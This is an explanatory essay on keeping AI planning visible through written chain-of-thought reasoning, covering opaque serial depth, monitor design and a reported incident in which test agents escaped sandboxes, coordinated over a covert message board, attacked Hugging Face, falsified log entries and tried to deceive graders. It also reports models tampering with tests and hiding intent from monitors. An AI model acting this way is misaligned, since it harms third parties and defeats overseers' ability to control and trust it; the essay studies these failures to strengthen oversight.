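# Preventing Hidden Planning in AI by Requiring Written Reasoning

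## How written reasoning could keep an AI's planning visible

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time. Since about 2024, developers have trained the most capable models to write out reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer a question or take an action. Because the CoT is mostly in ordinary language, a person or a second AI system can read it and step in before the model acts. Some AI safety researchers want to require that a model's longer planning pass through this written text. They worry about planning that happens instead in the numbers inside the network, which nobody can yet read reliably.

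### Searching for the best plan

Plan search means generating candidate courses of action, predicting their results, scoring them and choosing the best. For example, a delivery driver with six stops can visit them in 720 different orders (6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1). A program can list all 720, use a map to predict how long each would take, score each by its predicted time and choose the fastest. Most real planners can't list every option (ten stops already allow 3,628,800 orders), so they pursue only the promising candidates, but the procedure is otherwise the same.

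Now suppose the map wrongly marks a footbridge between two of the stops as a road. Those two stops are neighbours in 240 of the 720 orders, so a driver who picked an order at random would have a one in three chance of ending up at the bridge. The program that scores all 720 will choose a route over the bridge every time, provided the false shortcut saves enough minutes. The search itself works correctly, but a plan can score highest either because it is good or because its score is too high. The more candidates a search compares, the more chances it has to find one whose score is too high.

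Some researchers worry about AI systems that compare candidate plans internally and choose the one with the highest score. Their concern is with systems that can do anything a person can do with a computer and an internet connection, and whose score stands in for something hard to define, such as whether a manager would approve of the result. A plan that deceives the manager may then outscore an honest one. Milder forms of gaming a score already occur. NIST, the US standards institute, describes how researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw models raise their scores on programming tasks by modifying the tests or the scoring code. Scale AI, another evaluator, caught models looking up benchmark answers online, and their performance fell by about 15% when it blocked a site that hosted many of the benchmarks. In these cases, models scored well without doing what the testers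 wanted. This doesn't show that they compared candidate plans internally, since training that rewards high scores can instil such habits without any search.

Refusing to build systems that search for high-scoring plans would mean giving up a useful ability, and nobody has yet offered a safe substitute of similar power. A network trained on hard tasks may also learn to search even if no developer programmed it to. If it does so in its internal numbers and writes none of it down, the result is hidden planning.

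The proposal to require written reasoning assumes that capable systems will plan, and it aims to make them plan in text that people can read. Whether anyone can force them to do so depends on how the network works.

### Why a transformer has to write things down

Nearly all leading language models are transformers, a design introduced in 2017. Text enters a transformer as tokens, each a word or piece of a word, and the network turns each token into a long list of numbers. Each list then passes through a series of layers, and every layer changes it with a fixed amount of arithmetic. In many layers, a mechanism called attention also mixes in information from the lists for earlier tokens. The numbers the layers produce are called the model's activations. After the last layer, the network computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one using those probabilities.

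Each run of the model, from the input to the next token, is called a forward pass. The software then appends the new token to the text and starts another pass with the longer text as input.

Suppose a 50-layer network works out an intermediate result at layer 40. Layers 41 through 50 can use that result, both for the current token and, through attention, when the network processes later tokens. The result can get back to layer 1 only through the token that the software draws at the end of the pass. If the model puts the result into words, those words enter the next pass at layer 1, and all 50 layers can work on the result again.

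Suppose a smaller network has four layers, each able to carry out one step of a calculation, and its task has ten steps, each of which needs the result of the step before.

1. The first pass completes steps 1 to 4 and runs out of layers. The model writes down the result of step 4.
2. The second pass starts from that note and completes steps 5 to 8. The model writes down the result of step 8.
3. The third pass completes steps 9 and 10 and gives the answer.

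Without the two notes, the model can't do the task, however many numbers each layer handles at once. Real layers do more than one simple step, and a result may take many tokens to write, but real models have the same kind of limit. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, July 2025) makes the general point that in a transformer, any sufficiently long chain of reasoning steps must pass through the chain of thought somewhere. It is a position paper with about forty authors, many of them from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

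The limit applies only to steps that have to follow one another. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) stress in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* that a network can do a vast amount of work in parallel. None of the 720 time predictions for the van depends on any other, so a wide enough network could make them all at once. Adding up the legs of each route in pairs takes three rounds, and finding the best of the 720 by a knockout tournament takes ten, so about thirteen steps in a row would cover the sums and comparisons for a search through every possible plan. A small plan search might well fit inside one forward pass, but only tests can show whether trained models carry out such searches.

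Planning is harder to fit into a single forward pass when later choices depend on how earlier ones turn out. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite a complexity theory result about Markov decision processes, a standard mathematical model of sequential decisions in which each action changes the situation and chance plays a part. Under widely believed conjectures, no computation with only a few successive steps can solve the planning problem for these processes in general. They infer that a network of limited depth would struggle to do a lot of planning within a single forward pass. The inference is reasonable, but the result describes how difficulty grows with problem size, and it doesn't establish how many moves a particular model can plan before it has to start writing.

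Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure the limit by opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of computation that passes through no readable intermediate step. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) note in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* that this depth is proportional to the number of layers in a standard transformer. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary from September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra instead uses recurrent depth, running the same layers several times before it produces a token. Sheffield and colleagues quote OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

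### Why people can read what it writes

The argument so far shows that information must pass through the tokens, but not that a person could understand it. A model could in principle use ordinary words as a private code, with meanings unrelated to their usual ones.

Pretraining gives a reason to expect that a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, will use words with their ordinary meanings. In this phase, the first and largest for most models, the network learns to predict human-written text, and it would predict badly if it treated words very differently from the people who wrote them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say this gives the model a "natural language prior", meaning that when it later writes notes for its own use, it starts from the meanings it learned. Developers then train the model further to solve hard problems, so the chain of thought has to help with that as well as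 resemble human text. They judge that this later training has so far shaped the chain of thought less than pretraining has, but warn that a large increase in it could change that.

Korbak and colleagues combine both parts of the argument in what they call the externalized reasoning property. It holds that, for sufficiently difficult tasks, a transformer must use its chain of thought as working memory, and that humans can understand this chain of thought by default. The need for working memory comes from the architecture, but readability depends on training, and developers can undo it without changing the architecture.

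The idea of using this text for oversight goes back to 2022. Scientific American recounts that a team at Google introduced the term "chain-of-thought prompting" that year for a way of getting language models to show their thinking. In August, Tamera Lanham published *Externalized reasoning oversight*, which proposed making a model think out loud and checking the reasoning itself for deception or power-seeking before the model acted.

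### Having to write and tending to write

Korbak and colleagues give two reasons to expect that a chain of thought will expose a model's plans. The first is necessity, since on some tasks the model can't succeed without writing out its reasoning. The second is what they call a propensity, meaning that models often write out their reasoning even when they could manage without it.

Current models that exploited flaws in their tests, or fell for malicious instructions on a website, have often said so in the chain of thought, sometimes as bluntly as "Let's hack". In a November talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak (2025) added that models often fail to keep a piece of information out of the chain of thought even when told to. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, which predates Astra, found most leading reasoning models "fairly monitorable, though not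 perfectly so". In its tests, monitors that read the chain of thought did far better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs, and longer chains of thought were easier to monitor.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to each reason, and Korbak and colleagues say the same of the examples in their own paper. The question matters because a model with something to hide could leave out reasoning it writes only by habit, but not reasoning it has to write down to complete the task.

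Suppose a model could sabotage some software, and the sabotage is simple enough to work out in a single forward pass. If the model mentions it in the chain of thought, it does so out of habit. The model could lose that habit through further training or because it knows someone is reading. The chain of thought would then look innocent and the sabotage would go ahead.

Sabotaging code can take real planning. The model may have to find a flaw that reviewers will miss, trace how it interacts with the rest of the code and prepare an explanation in case someone asks. If that is more than the model can do in its activations, it must write some of it down or fail. A model that wants to hide its plan can leave out any reasoning it writes only out of habit, so a rule that has to hold against such a model can rely only on the reasoning it needs to write down.

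Even when a model has to reason in writing, its planning may not be visible. It might encode its reasoning, or write out the harmless parts and keep the incriminating part in its activations. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge both possibilities and leave open whether the worst harms always require difficult reasoning. For example, an AI system that already has authority over a company's payments could misuse it without an elaborate plan.

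The set of tasks that require written reasoning is also shrinking. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, by Ward, Gould and Woodruff, found that the length of task a model can complete without a chain of thought has doubled roughly every year. With each doubling, models no longer need to write out their reasoning for some tasks, and a monitor can then rely only on their habit of doing so.

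A harmful plan in the chain of thought is therefore good reason to stop the model, but a clean chain of thought is weak evidence of safety if the task was easy enough to do without one. Korbak and colleagues warn against taking false comfort from it. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) also says that highly advanced models may learn to hide their intentions deliberately, and recommends monitoring as one of several layers of protection.

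### What a reader of the plan can do with it

A monitor is usually another automated system that reads the chain of thought and flags anything suspicious. The developer's software can then block the action, replace it with a safer one, or send the case to a person for review.

The van's finished route is a list of six addresses, and nothing in it looks odd. The written search shows how the program chose that route, including the orders it rejected, the predicted times and the two-minute crossing that put the chosen route ahead. A dispatcher who knows the town will spot that the crossing is a footbridge, but one who doesn't will approve the route, because the program has no information that the bridge is too narrow for a van and so the text doesn't mention it.

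A page on the website If Anyone Builds It, *But some AIs partly think in English — doesn't that help?*, describes a more worrying case, in which an AI writes out a description of its situation, applies some metrics and takes the highest-rated action. That action involves lying to the people in charge, but words such as "lie" or "cheat" never appear. The AI would satisfy a requirement to reason in writing, because its search for a plan is fully written down, but a monitor that scanned for admissions of bad intent would find none.

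The objection seems right, so a monitor needs to know enough about the world to work out where a plan leads, including effects that the model never considered. That is much harder than looking for phrases that suggest bad intent, but it is still easier when the monitor can read the model's candidates, predictions and scores than when it can see only the final action.

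## Deciding what the rule forbids and what it permits

A monitor can only read what a model writes, so anyone who wants to rely on one needs a rule about planning that happens elsewhere. A drafter could choose between three versions:

- A full ban forbids all plan search, even when the model does it in written text.
- A writing rule allows plan search in text that a monitor reads and forbids it anywhere else.
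- A depth cap doesn't mention plan search. It limits opaque serial depth, the longest run of unwritten steps that a network's design allows.

### What each version costs and how to spot a violation

The full ban would rule out the most useful work, because much of that work involves comparing options, as when a programmer weighs two fixes for a bug or a dispatcher compares routes for a van. A model under a full ban could follow instructions and repeat procedures it had learned, but it would have to go with the first idea it produced.

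An inspector could easily catch a model that lists its options and picks one in its chain of thought, but would miss a search that happened in the activations. Developers who trained a model to obey the ban would penalise only the searches they could see, so the model might learn to search without writing. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) similarly reports that when the company penalised models for "bad thoughts" in the chain of thought, most of the misbehaviour continued and the models hid their intent.

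The writing rule allows the model to plan, but planning takes longer and costs more when the model has to write it out. Developers also give up designs that reason in vectors, which might be faster or more capable. Nobody could follow the rule exactly, because a network may compare two possible words before it outputs one, and no known training would prevent such comparisons. The rule therefore needs a threshold, such as "no unwritten search long enough to produce a dangerous plan".

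Since nobody can observe violations directly, evaluators have to test what the model can do when it can't write out its reasoning. If it still solves unfamiliar planning problems, the developer can't claim that its planning has to go through text. Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, proposes rerunning the usual tests for dangerous abilities under this restriction. Schulz warns that blocking the model's reasoning section isn't enough, because the model can reason in its reply instead. These tests measure only ability, so they can't show whether the model searched for a plan without writing it down on a particular occasion.

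How much a depth cap restricts developers depends on where it is set. A cap just above the depth of ordinary transformers would not affect their developers today. It would rule out networks that run the same layers many times or pass vectors from step to step for long stretches, and developers would lose any gains those designs offer. Violations are easiest to spot under this version of the rule, since anyone with the full design can calculate the depth before training starts. A developer can therefore promise in advance to respect a depth cap, but can only find out whether a model meets the writing rule by testing it after training.

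The weakness of a depth cap is that a network's depth doesn't show what the network uses it for. A cap high enough to allow a modern language model would probably also allow the search through the van's routes, and it might forbid a very deep network that only removes noise from recordings.

### Five hard cases

| Case | Full ban | Writing rule | Depth cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chess network finds a strong move in one pass | Forbidden if the network looks ahead | Forbidden if the network looks ahead, unless the rule exempts narrow systems | Permitted below the cap |
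| A model repeats a memorised route | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted below the cap |
| A model writes out and scores every plan | Forbidden | Permitted | Permitted below the cap |
| A model calls a separate search program | Forbidden | Permitted if a monitor can read the program's goal and its result | Depends on whether the program counts |
| Several agents plan together in text | Forbidden | Permitted if a monitor reads every channel they use | Permitted below the cap |

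A chess network that makes a strong move may have compared several lines of play, or it may have recognised a familiar kind of position. Researchers have found some evidence of look-ahead inside such networks, but the move alone doesn't prove that the network searched for it. A monitor can't tell either, because there is no text to read, as Schulz points out about AlphaZero, a game-playing system that only takes in inputs and puts out actions. Forbidding such a network would bring little safety, since it can only move chess pieces. The writing rule should exempt systems this narrow and apply to general ones. If a general model could look several moves ahead without writing, that would be a warning sign, because it might use the ability on something other than chess.

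All three versions of the rule permit the memorised route, because the model saw the best order for these six stops during training and repeats it without searching. To an inspector, however, it looks the same as hidden planning, since both produce a good answer with no written reasoning. One way to tell them apart is to close a street or move a stop. A model that searches will find the new best route, while one that only remembers will give the old route or a poor one. A memorised plan can still do harm, for instance if a model repeats a known method of fraud, but the writing rule doesn't cover that, so a developer needs other safeguards.

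The full ban forbids a model from writing out and scoring every plan, even though people can check this kind of planning best. That is a good reason to reject the ban. The writing rule permits this planning as long as the written scores determine the choice. A model that chooses in its activations and writes the comparison afterwards breaks the rule while appearing to follow it. Even a search that follows the rule may end in an unacceptable plan, which the monitor should still block.

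Suppose the model sends six addresses to a separate route planner, which tries all 720 orders and returns the best. The system as a whole has searched, even though the model hasn't. If the writing rule covered only the model, a developer could comply by moving all the planning into another program. The rule should therefore cover the whole system and require that a monitor can read which goal the program pursued and what it returned. An ordinary route planner passes because people wrote its code and anyone can see that it looks for the shortest time. A second neural network fails if it returns a finished plan without showing how it got there. If the rule includes a depth cap, the drafter has to say whether outside programs count toward it. Counting only neural networks seems sensible, since an ordinary program can run for millions of steps that anyone could check in its code.

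Several agents planning in text are harder to judge than one, because no single agent needs to write down the whole plan. One might ask for a password, another supply it and another use it. A monitor that reads each agent separately could miss what they are doing together. The agents might also write to one another somewhere the monitor doesn't look, which is no better for oversight than not writing at all. The rule should therefore count text as written only if the monitor receives it.

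The writing rule does best on these cases. A depth cap is still worth adding, because it is easy to check and limits how much planning a model could do without writing it down.

### The argument for the writing rule

Schulz sets out how a developer might use written reasoning in a safety case, a structured argument that an AI system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. The developer first shows that the model can't do anything catastrophic without its chain of thought. It then shows that a monitor would catch any dangerous reasoning in the chain of thought. The case for the writing rule has the same shape, and it rests on five premises:

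1. Dangerous plans need long serial reasoning.
2. Such reasoning must pass through text.
3. The text reveals the plan.
4. Someone reads the text and acts on it in time.
5. Training and competition do not undo any of this.

If all five are true, a model can't carry out a dangerous plan without giving someone a chance to stop it. The argument fails if any one of them is false. If each independently had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five were true would be only about 59%.

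The first premise doesn't cover every kind of harm, as the memorised fraud shows. Schulz accepts this and says any route to catastrophe without readable reasoning needs a separate safety case. Schulz's third premise doesn't require the chain of thought to report everything that shaped the model's answer. The chain of thought can contain irrelevant material, and the model can do harmless work without writing it down, so long as it can't work out anything dangerous without the monitor noticing.

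The fourth premise depends on the developer's staff and systems as well as the model. Even if a model writes all its plans in plain English, the developer might have nobody reading them.

### What happened when nobody was reading

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit security flaws. The test, ExploitGym, gives an AI agent (a model that can run commands and use software on its own) a program with a known flaw, which the agent has to exploit to retrieve a hidden piece of data. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and it ran the agents in sandboxes, closed environments that should have kept them off the internet and apart from one another.

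Two reports from 26 August describe what went wrong, one by OpenAI and the other METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, produced the METR report. They spent six days at OpenAI and studied records of about 1,300 agent runs, including the chains of thought.

Many of the agents had tasks with no solution. According to OpenAI, no model has ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another. Agents that were stuck looked for ways to cheat. Some discovered they could leave messages in a shared service that supplied them with software, and about 1,200 agents came to use it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. Agents also found a way onto the internet, and between 11 and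 13 July about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

METR concluded that the AIs mainly wanted to find out how the test was scored. By then they had a way to produce the hidden data without solving their tasks, but they believed a scorer would read their records and disqualify them for cheating. OpenAI hadn't set up any such check.

This was planning by several agents in text, on a scale that few people would have thought to cover in a rule. Some agents acted as coordinators and handed out work. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received assignments that traced back to one coordinator. The agents also wrote down that they were doing something wrong. "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra," one noted in its chain of thought. Another went ahead anyway, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". METR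 found such admissions often, though it searched a sample of only 10 to 30 records. OpenAI likewise describes the models as "highly explicit" in their chains of thought about trying to deceive the automated graders.

So the text revealed the plan, at least to people who went back and read it. OpenAI had mostly monitored the written reasoning of the coding agents its own staff used, and less than 0.1% of that traffic went unmonitored, according to IT Brief UK. It monitored research runs less closely. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) adds that the company had also focused its monitoring on its most advanced training runs, but hadn't monitored every run in which a model could use tools.

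OpenAI has since widened its monitoring. The company says that if the new system had been running in July, it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

### How far to trust the missed alarm

An alarm at that point would have been useful because it would have come more than a day before the leak, when the agents didn't yet have the login credentials of Hugging Face users. According to OpenAI's timeline, internal data first leaked from Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July. The agents had found the credentials about nineteen hours earlier, at 09:41 on 10 July. OpenAI now aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the run if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes, which would have left plenty of time to act before the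 leak.

METR didn't check OpenAI's claim, because the agreed scope of its investigation left out how well the safeguards worked. OpenAI also made the claim after studying the incident and improving its ability to detect this sort of behaviour, and a monitor will naturally do well on a case that its builders already know. The claim also doesn't show how much the written reasoning alone would have contributed, because the new system starts with detectors that inspect the model's activations, and automated investigators then examine the reasoning and the actions. Text this explicit would probably have set off an alarm, but nobody outside OpenAI has shown this.

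Even a good alarm only helps if someone acts on it, and OpenAI had earlier warnings:

- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents getting onto the internet without permission.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert about suspicious network activity. Responders traced it to agents in an ExploitGym test that were using the shared service as a message board, and the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to stop.
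- On 5 July, after the shared service had crashed, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. They took it offline and fixed some of its weaknesses, and OpenAI restarted its security tests on 7 July.

OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents didn't grasp the significance of the message board in early July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says more bluntly that OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. OpenAI next noticed suspicious activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.

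The alerts of 27 June and 5 July came from tools that monitor networks and services, not from anyone reading the agents' reasoning. The on-call staff might have stopped the run if they had seen a chain of thought in which an agent admitted it had no permission. But they already knew about the message board and let the run continue. In a test that asks agents to hack, staff can easily mistake alarming behaviour for the test working as intended. They might have responded the same way to an alert from a better monitor if they had no instruction to pause when in doubt.

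### Reading millions of records

Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that monitoring the chain of thought offers little practical protection. A monitor that can spot a problem in one agent's record may not be able to raise useful alarms across millions of records.

METR's experience gives this some support. Most of the records were very long, often many millions of tokens, so the investigators gave much of the reading to AI agents and used roughly $400,000 in computing credits. They say these agents were often unreliable. One described an intruder's deceptive behaviour without making clear that it was malicious. The reading agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack, and METR couldn't rule out that the reading agents had misled its investigators.

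METR, however, had to reconstruct the whole episode, while a monitor only has to detect that something is wrong. Even a poor monitor that flags just one in a hundred agents that join an attack would raise about seven alarms if there were 700 attackers. But OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, and if the same monitor also flagged one in a hundred of 20,000 innocent agents, staff would receive 200 false alarms too. At half an hour each, those would take 100 hours to check. Küsters is right that spotting a problem isn't enough, but whether monitoring works at this scale depends on how often it raises false alarms. OpenAI's claim about July doesn't include a false-alarm rate.

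Schulz expects that monitoring a widely used model will have to run mostly without humans, because there is too much to read in the time available. Somebody still has to check the monitor, and agents reporting on each other can't replace that check. METR searched all its records for agents that considered warning a human about what other agents were doing. It found between three and six, and none of them gave the warning.

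The agents also tried to change the evidence. METR found that about 7% of the records contained falsified entries, all from small experiments, in which the recorded result of an action wasn't the real one. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. It isn't clear how both statements can be true, unless METR's records differed from those logs. METR noticed little interest among the agents in changing their chains of thought, which often revealed the tampering. A cleverer agent might change those too, so the monitor needs a copy that agents can't reach.

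In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, a November blog post, James Henry (2026), who works on ways to read models' activations, disagrees with the physicist Barak Shoshany, who cited the incident as proof that containment and monitoring are "disproven". Shoshany has a point about containment, because the sandboxes did fail. Henry has the better argument on monitoring, which is that by OpenAI's own account it wasn't running, so the incident didn't test it.

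The fourth premise was false at OpenAI in July, but the company could make it true by spending more money. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors, and a developer in a hurry will be tempted to save that expense. A writing rule should require monitoring on every run in which a model can use tools, including internal tests of models that the developer never plans to release. It should also set a deadline for checking an alarm and name someone who must pause the run if the check isn't finished by then.

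## Calculating how much reasoning an architecture can hide

The second premise of the argument for the writing rule is that a model has to write down its longer reasoning. Paying for a monitor to read everything the model writes makes sense only if this is true. Whether it is true depends on how much the network can work out between one piece of readable text and the next, and the network's opaque serial depth limits that amount.

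The simplest measure would be the number of layers. *The Translucent Thoughts Hypotheses and Their Implications*, an informal essay on the same idea, assumed that a transformer carries out only as many successive steps as it has layers, and conjectured that no single forward pass could find an effective plan to defeat humanity. But "layer" has no fixed meaning. Brown-Cohen and colleagues at Google DeepMind ask whether an operation that merely rescales the numbers should count as a layer, and whether an attention layer should count for more than a simpler one. A developer under a cap on layers could comply by relabelling the parts, so the researchers measure depth in a unit that doesn't depend on the labels.

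### Turning a network into a circuit

The unit comes from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much work different problems require. A circuit, in this sense, is a diagram of a calculation. Numbers enter on wires, each gate does one simple operation on the numbers that reach it and passes on the result, and nothing loops back. Brown-Cohen and colleagues permit two kinds of gate:

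- A gate can combine two numbers by addition, multiplication, taking the larger or smaller of the two, or another operation for which grouping doesn't matter.
- A gate can apply a function to a single number, provided the function consists of smooth pieces. One example is the ReLU, common in neural networks, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero.

The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to an output, so running gates in parallel doesn't increase it. If every gate had its own processor and took one step, the depth would be the number of steps the whole calculation took.

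Each gate can combine only two numbers, so a long sum takes several steps. A circuit can add eight numbers in three steps, by adding pairs to get four sums, then two, then one. In general, adding n numbers takes ⌈log₂ n⌉ steps, which is the number of times n must be halved to reach one, rounded up. A sum of 1,000 numbers takes 10 steps, and a sum of a million takes 20.

Different circuits can compute the same function, and some are deeper than they need to be. Adding the eight numbers one after another would take seven steps instead of three. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore define a network's depth by the shallowest circuit that does the same job:

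depth of a network = the minimum, over all circuits that compute the same function, of the longest path through the circuit

The circuit's size may also grow only as a polynomial in the network's number of parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). Otherwise a circuit could replace any calculation, however long, with a giant table of stored answers. For prompts of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 262,144, the number of entries in such a table would have more than 5,000 digits. The limit hardly matters for today's transformers, because looking up an answer in the table would take more steps than the network itself takes. It could matter for much deeper designs.

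A language model runs many times to produce one answer, so the full calculation is a chain of copies of the network, each passing its token to the copies after it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues mark some points in this chain as readable and define opaque serial depth as the greatest depth of calculation between one readable point and the next. In an ordinary transformer every token counts as readable, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens has the opaque serial depth of a single forward pass, the last one, which is the deepest because it processes the most text.

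Nobody has a practical way to find the shallowest circuit for a real network, since that would mean ruling out every shallower one. But an upper bound is easy to get, because the program that runs the network already describes one working circuit, and anyone can measure its longest path. The true depth can't exceed that length, so a developer whose bound is below the depth cap has certainly complied. If the bound is slightly above the cap, the developer can look for a shallower circuit before changing the design, since the true depth may be lower.

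### From nine steps to 11,662

Brown-Cohen and colleagues work through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each and one output:

1. Each unit in the first hidden layer multiplies the input by a weight and applies a ReLU, which takes 2 steps.
2. Each unit in the second hidden layer multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step), adds the products in pairs (2 steps) and applies a ReLU (1 step), which takes 4 steps.
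3. The output unit multiplies four numbers by weights (1 step) and adds the products (2 steps), which takes 3 steps.

The total is 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Widening each hidden layer from four units to 1,000, a factor of 250, would raise the total to 2 + 12 + 11 = 25, making the network less than three times as deep.

The same method works on full-sized models. Gemma 3 is a family of Google language models that anyone can download, and the smallest one Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure has about a billion parameters and 26 layers. In 22 of those layers, attention reaches back only 512 tokens, and each layer takes 169 steps. In the other four, attention covers the whole text, up to 32,768 tokens, and each layer takes 181 steps. Turning tokens into numbers at the start and numbers into a prediction at the end adds 48 steps, for a total of 22 × 169 + 4 × 181 + 48 = 4,490.

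| Model | Layers | Upper bound, by hand | Upper bound, by program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,490 | 5,728 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,206 | 7,958 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,754 | 11,268 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,662 | 14,856 |

The last column comes from a free program that Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote. It reads a network's code and calculates a bound in seconds, while a careful count by hand can take several hours. It overestimates by about 28% because it misses shortcuts, such as folding the addition of a constant into a sum the network already computes. An inspector could run the program first, then count by hand only for designs that land just above the cap.

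For a standard transformer with L layers, a width of D (how many numbers represent each token) and a text of T tokens, depth grows as O(L(log T + log D)), where the O means the formula leaves out constant factors. Doubling the number of layers roughly doubles the depth, while wider layers and longer texts add very little. For example, Gemma 3 1B has a depth of 4,490 steps, and doubling the length of the text adds eight more.

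A developer can therefore make a model much larger without making it much deeper. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of many alternative blocks. Their model has 91 billion parameters but uses only about 11 billion for each token. The program calculates its depth as 4,096, compared with 11,268 for Gemma 3 12B, and they conclude that mixture-of-experts designs probably lower depth. The comparison exaggerates the effect because their model has only 28 layers, while Gemma has 48, and they measured it on 512 tokens of text rather than the 128,000 they used for Gemma.

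### Whether planning fits under the limit

To relate the bound of 4,490 steps to how much planning a model could do in one pass, Brown-Cohen and colleagues use the result on Markov decision processes mentioned earlier, from *The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987). The planner's task is to find the best policy, a rule that gives the best action in every situation. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis proved that this task is complete for P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in time that grows at most polynomially with the problem's size.

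Littman, Dean and Kaelbling (2013), in *On the Complexity of Solving Markov Decision Problems*, explain that if someone found a fast parallel method for planning in Markov decision processes, every problem in P would have one too, which researchers consider unlikely. A fast parallel method is equivalent to a family of low-depth circuits, so a shallow network probably can't solve these planning problems in general.

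This result supports the second premise for large enough problems, but it still allows a lot of hidden planning. It is asymptotic, meaning that it applies to problems that grow without limit, so a small problem may still fit inside a single forward pass.

Value iteration, a standard planning method from the 1950s, works out the best action with one move left, then with two moves left, and so on. If there are 1,000 possible situations and eight possible actions in each, a circuit handles each extra move in 15 steps. It multiplies the chance of reaching each situation by that situation's value (1 step), adds the 1,000 products (10 steps), adds the action's immediate reward (1 step) and picks the best of the eight actions (3 steps). A plan ten moves long therefore takes 150 steps, and the limit on depth for Gemma 3 1B is about 30 times that. The plan needs 80 million multiplications, and a model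 with a billion parameters does more than that for every token. This doesn't show that Gemma plans this way, since training would have to produce the right weights, but the limit on depth wouldn't prevent it.

The result also describes the worst case. It implies that some problems can't be solved by any fast parallel method, but the problems a model faces may be easier. Littman and colleagues note that value iteration can find a good policy quite quickly in practice. A model that has seen thousands of similar situations may also recognise a promising action without looking ahead. The theorem is about finding the best policy, and a plan can be dangerous without being the best one.

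Wide parallel search is another gap. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis found that planning becomes easy to do in parallel when the result of every action is certain. For example, a network can work out whether a driver can get from one town to another by starting with the pairs of towns that a single road joins. It then finds the pairs within two roads of each other by checking every possible third town between them at once. Each round doubles the maximum route length, so ten rounds cover routes of up to 1,024 roads.

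This shortcut works because the planner can work out two halves of a route separately and then join them. When moves have random outcomes, the best choice in the first half depends on how well the second half could go after each possible outcome, so methods such as value iteration work backwards from the end one move at a time.

In *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), Merrill and Sabharwal prove that a transformer with 18 + 2⌈log₂ n⌉ layers can solve the road problem, telling whether a route exists among n places. Thirty layers are enough for 50 places, and 60 are enough for about a million. However, their method needs an input of roughly n³ tokens, so a model that can take in 131,072 tokens could handle only about 50 places. The proof also shows only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*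 (2025) cites experiments in which transformers had more trouble learning the task as the number of places grew.

The depth limit is most likely to matter for long plans in which each choice depends on how uncertain events turn out. Sabotage that has to get past several human reviewers might be an example, since the model can't be sure what each of them will notice. But the model also can't see what the reviewers already know, and Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed that planning with partial information is much harder still. In the worst case, it is unmanageable even for a model that writes everything down. A model that does well at it must be using shortcuts, and we can't tell from the theory whether those shortcuts fit inside one forward pass. A low depth is therefore a reason to expect very long planning to need text, but evaluators still have to test how much a trained model can plan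 without it.

### Redwood's version

Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the user decide which points in a computation count as readable. They suggest checking whether someone can answer questions about the model's reasoning from that point alone, or considering what training pushed the model to put there. They admit that both involve judgement. This is awkward for a rule, because a developer and an inspector could disagree about the same design.

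Redwood Research published a more specific standard on its blog on 10 September 2026, and Sheffield and colleagues later issued it as a paper. It sets three conditions for a readable point:

- Pretraining must have taught the model to produce material that people understand at that point. Code, images and audio qualify as well as text.
- The model may output only tokens that got their meaning from that pretraining, apart from a few with a known purpose, such as a marker for the end of a text. This excludes invented symbols and vectors.
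- Nobody may have altered the model so that it treats the tokens as a different kind of data, for example as a code for its own activations.

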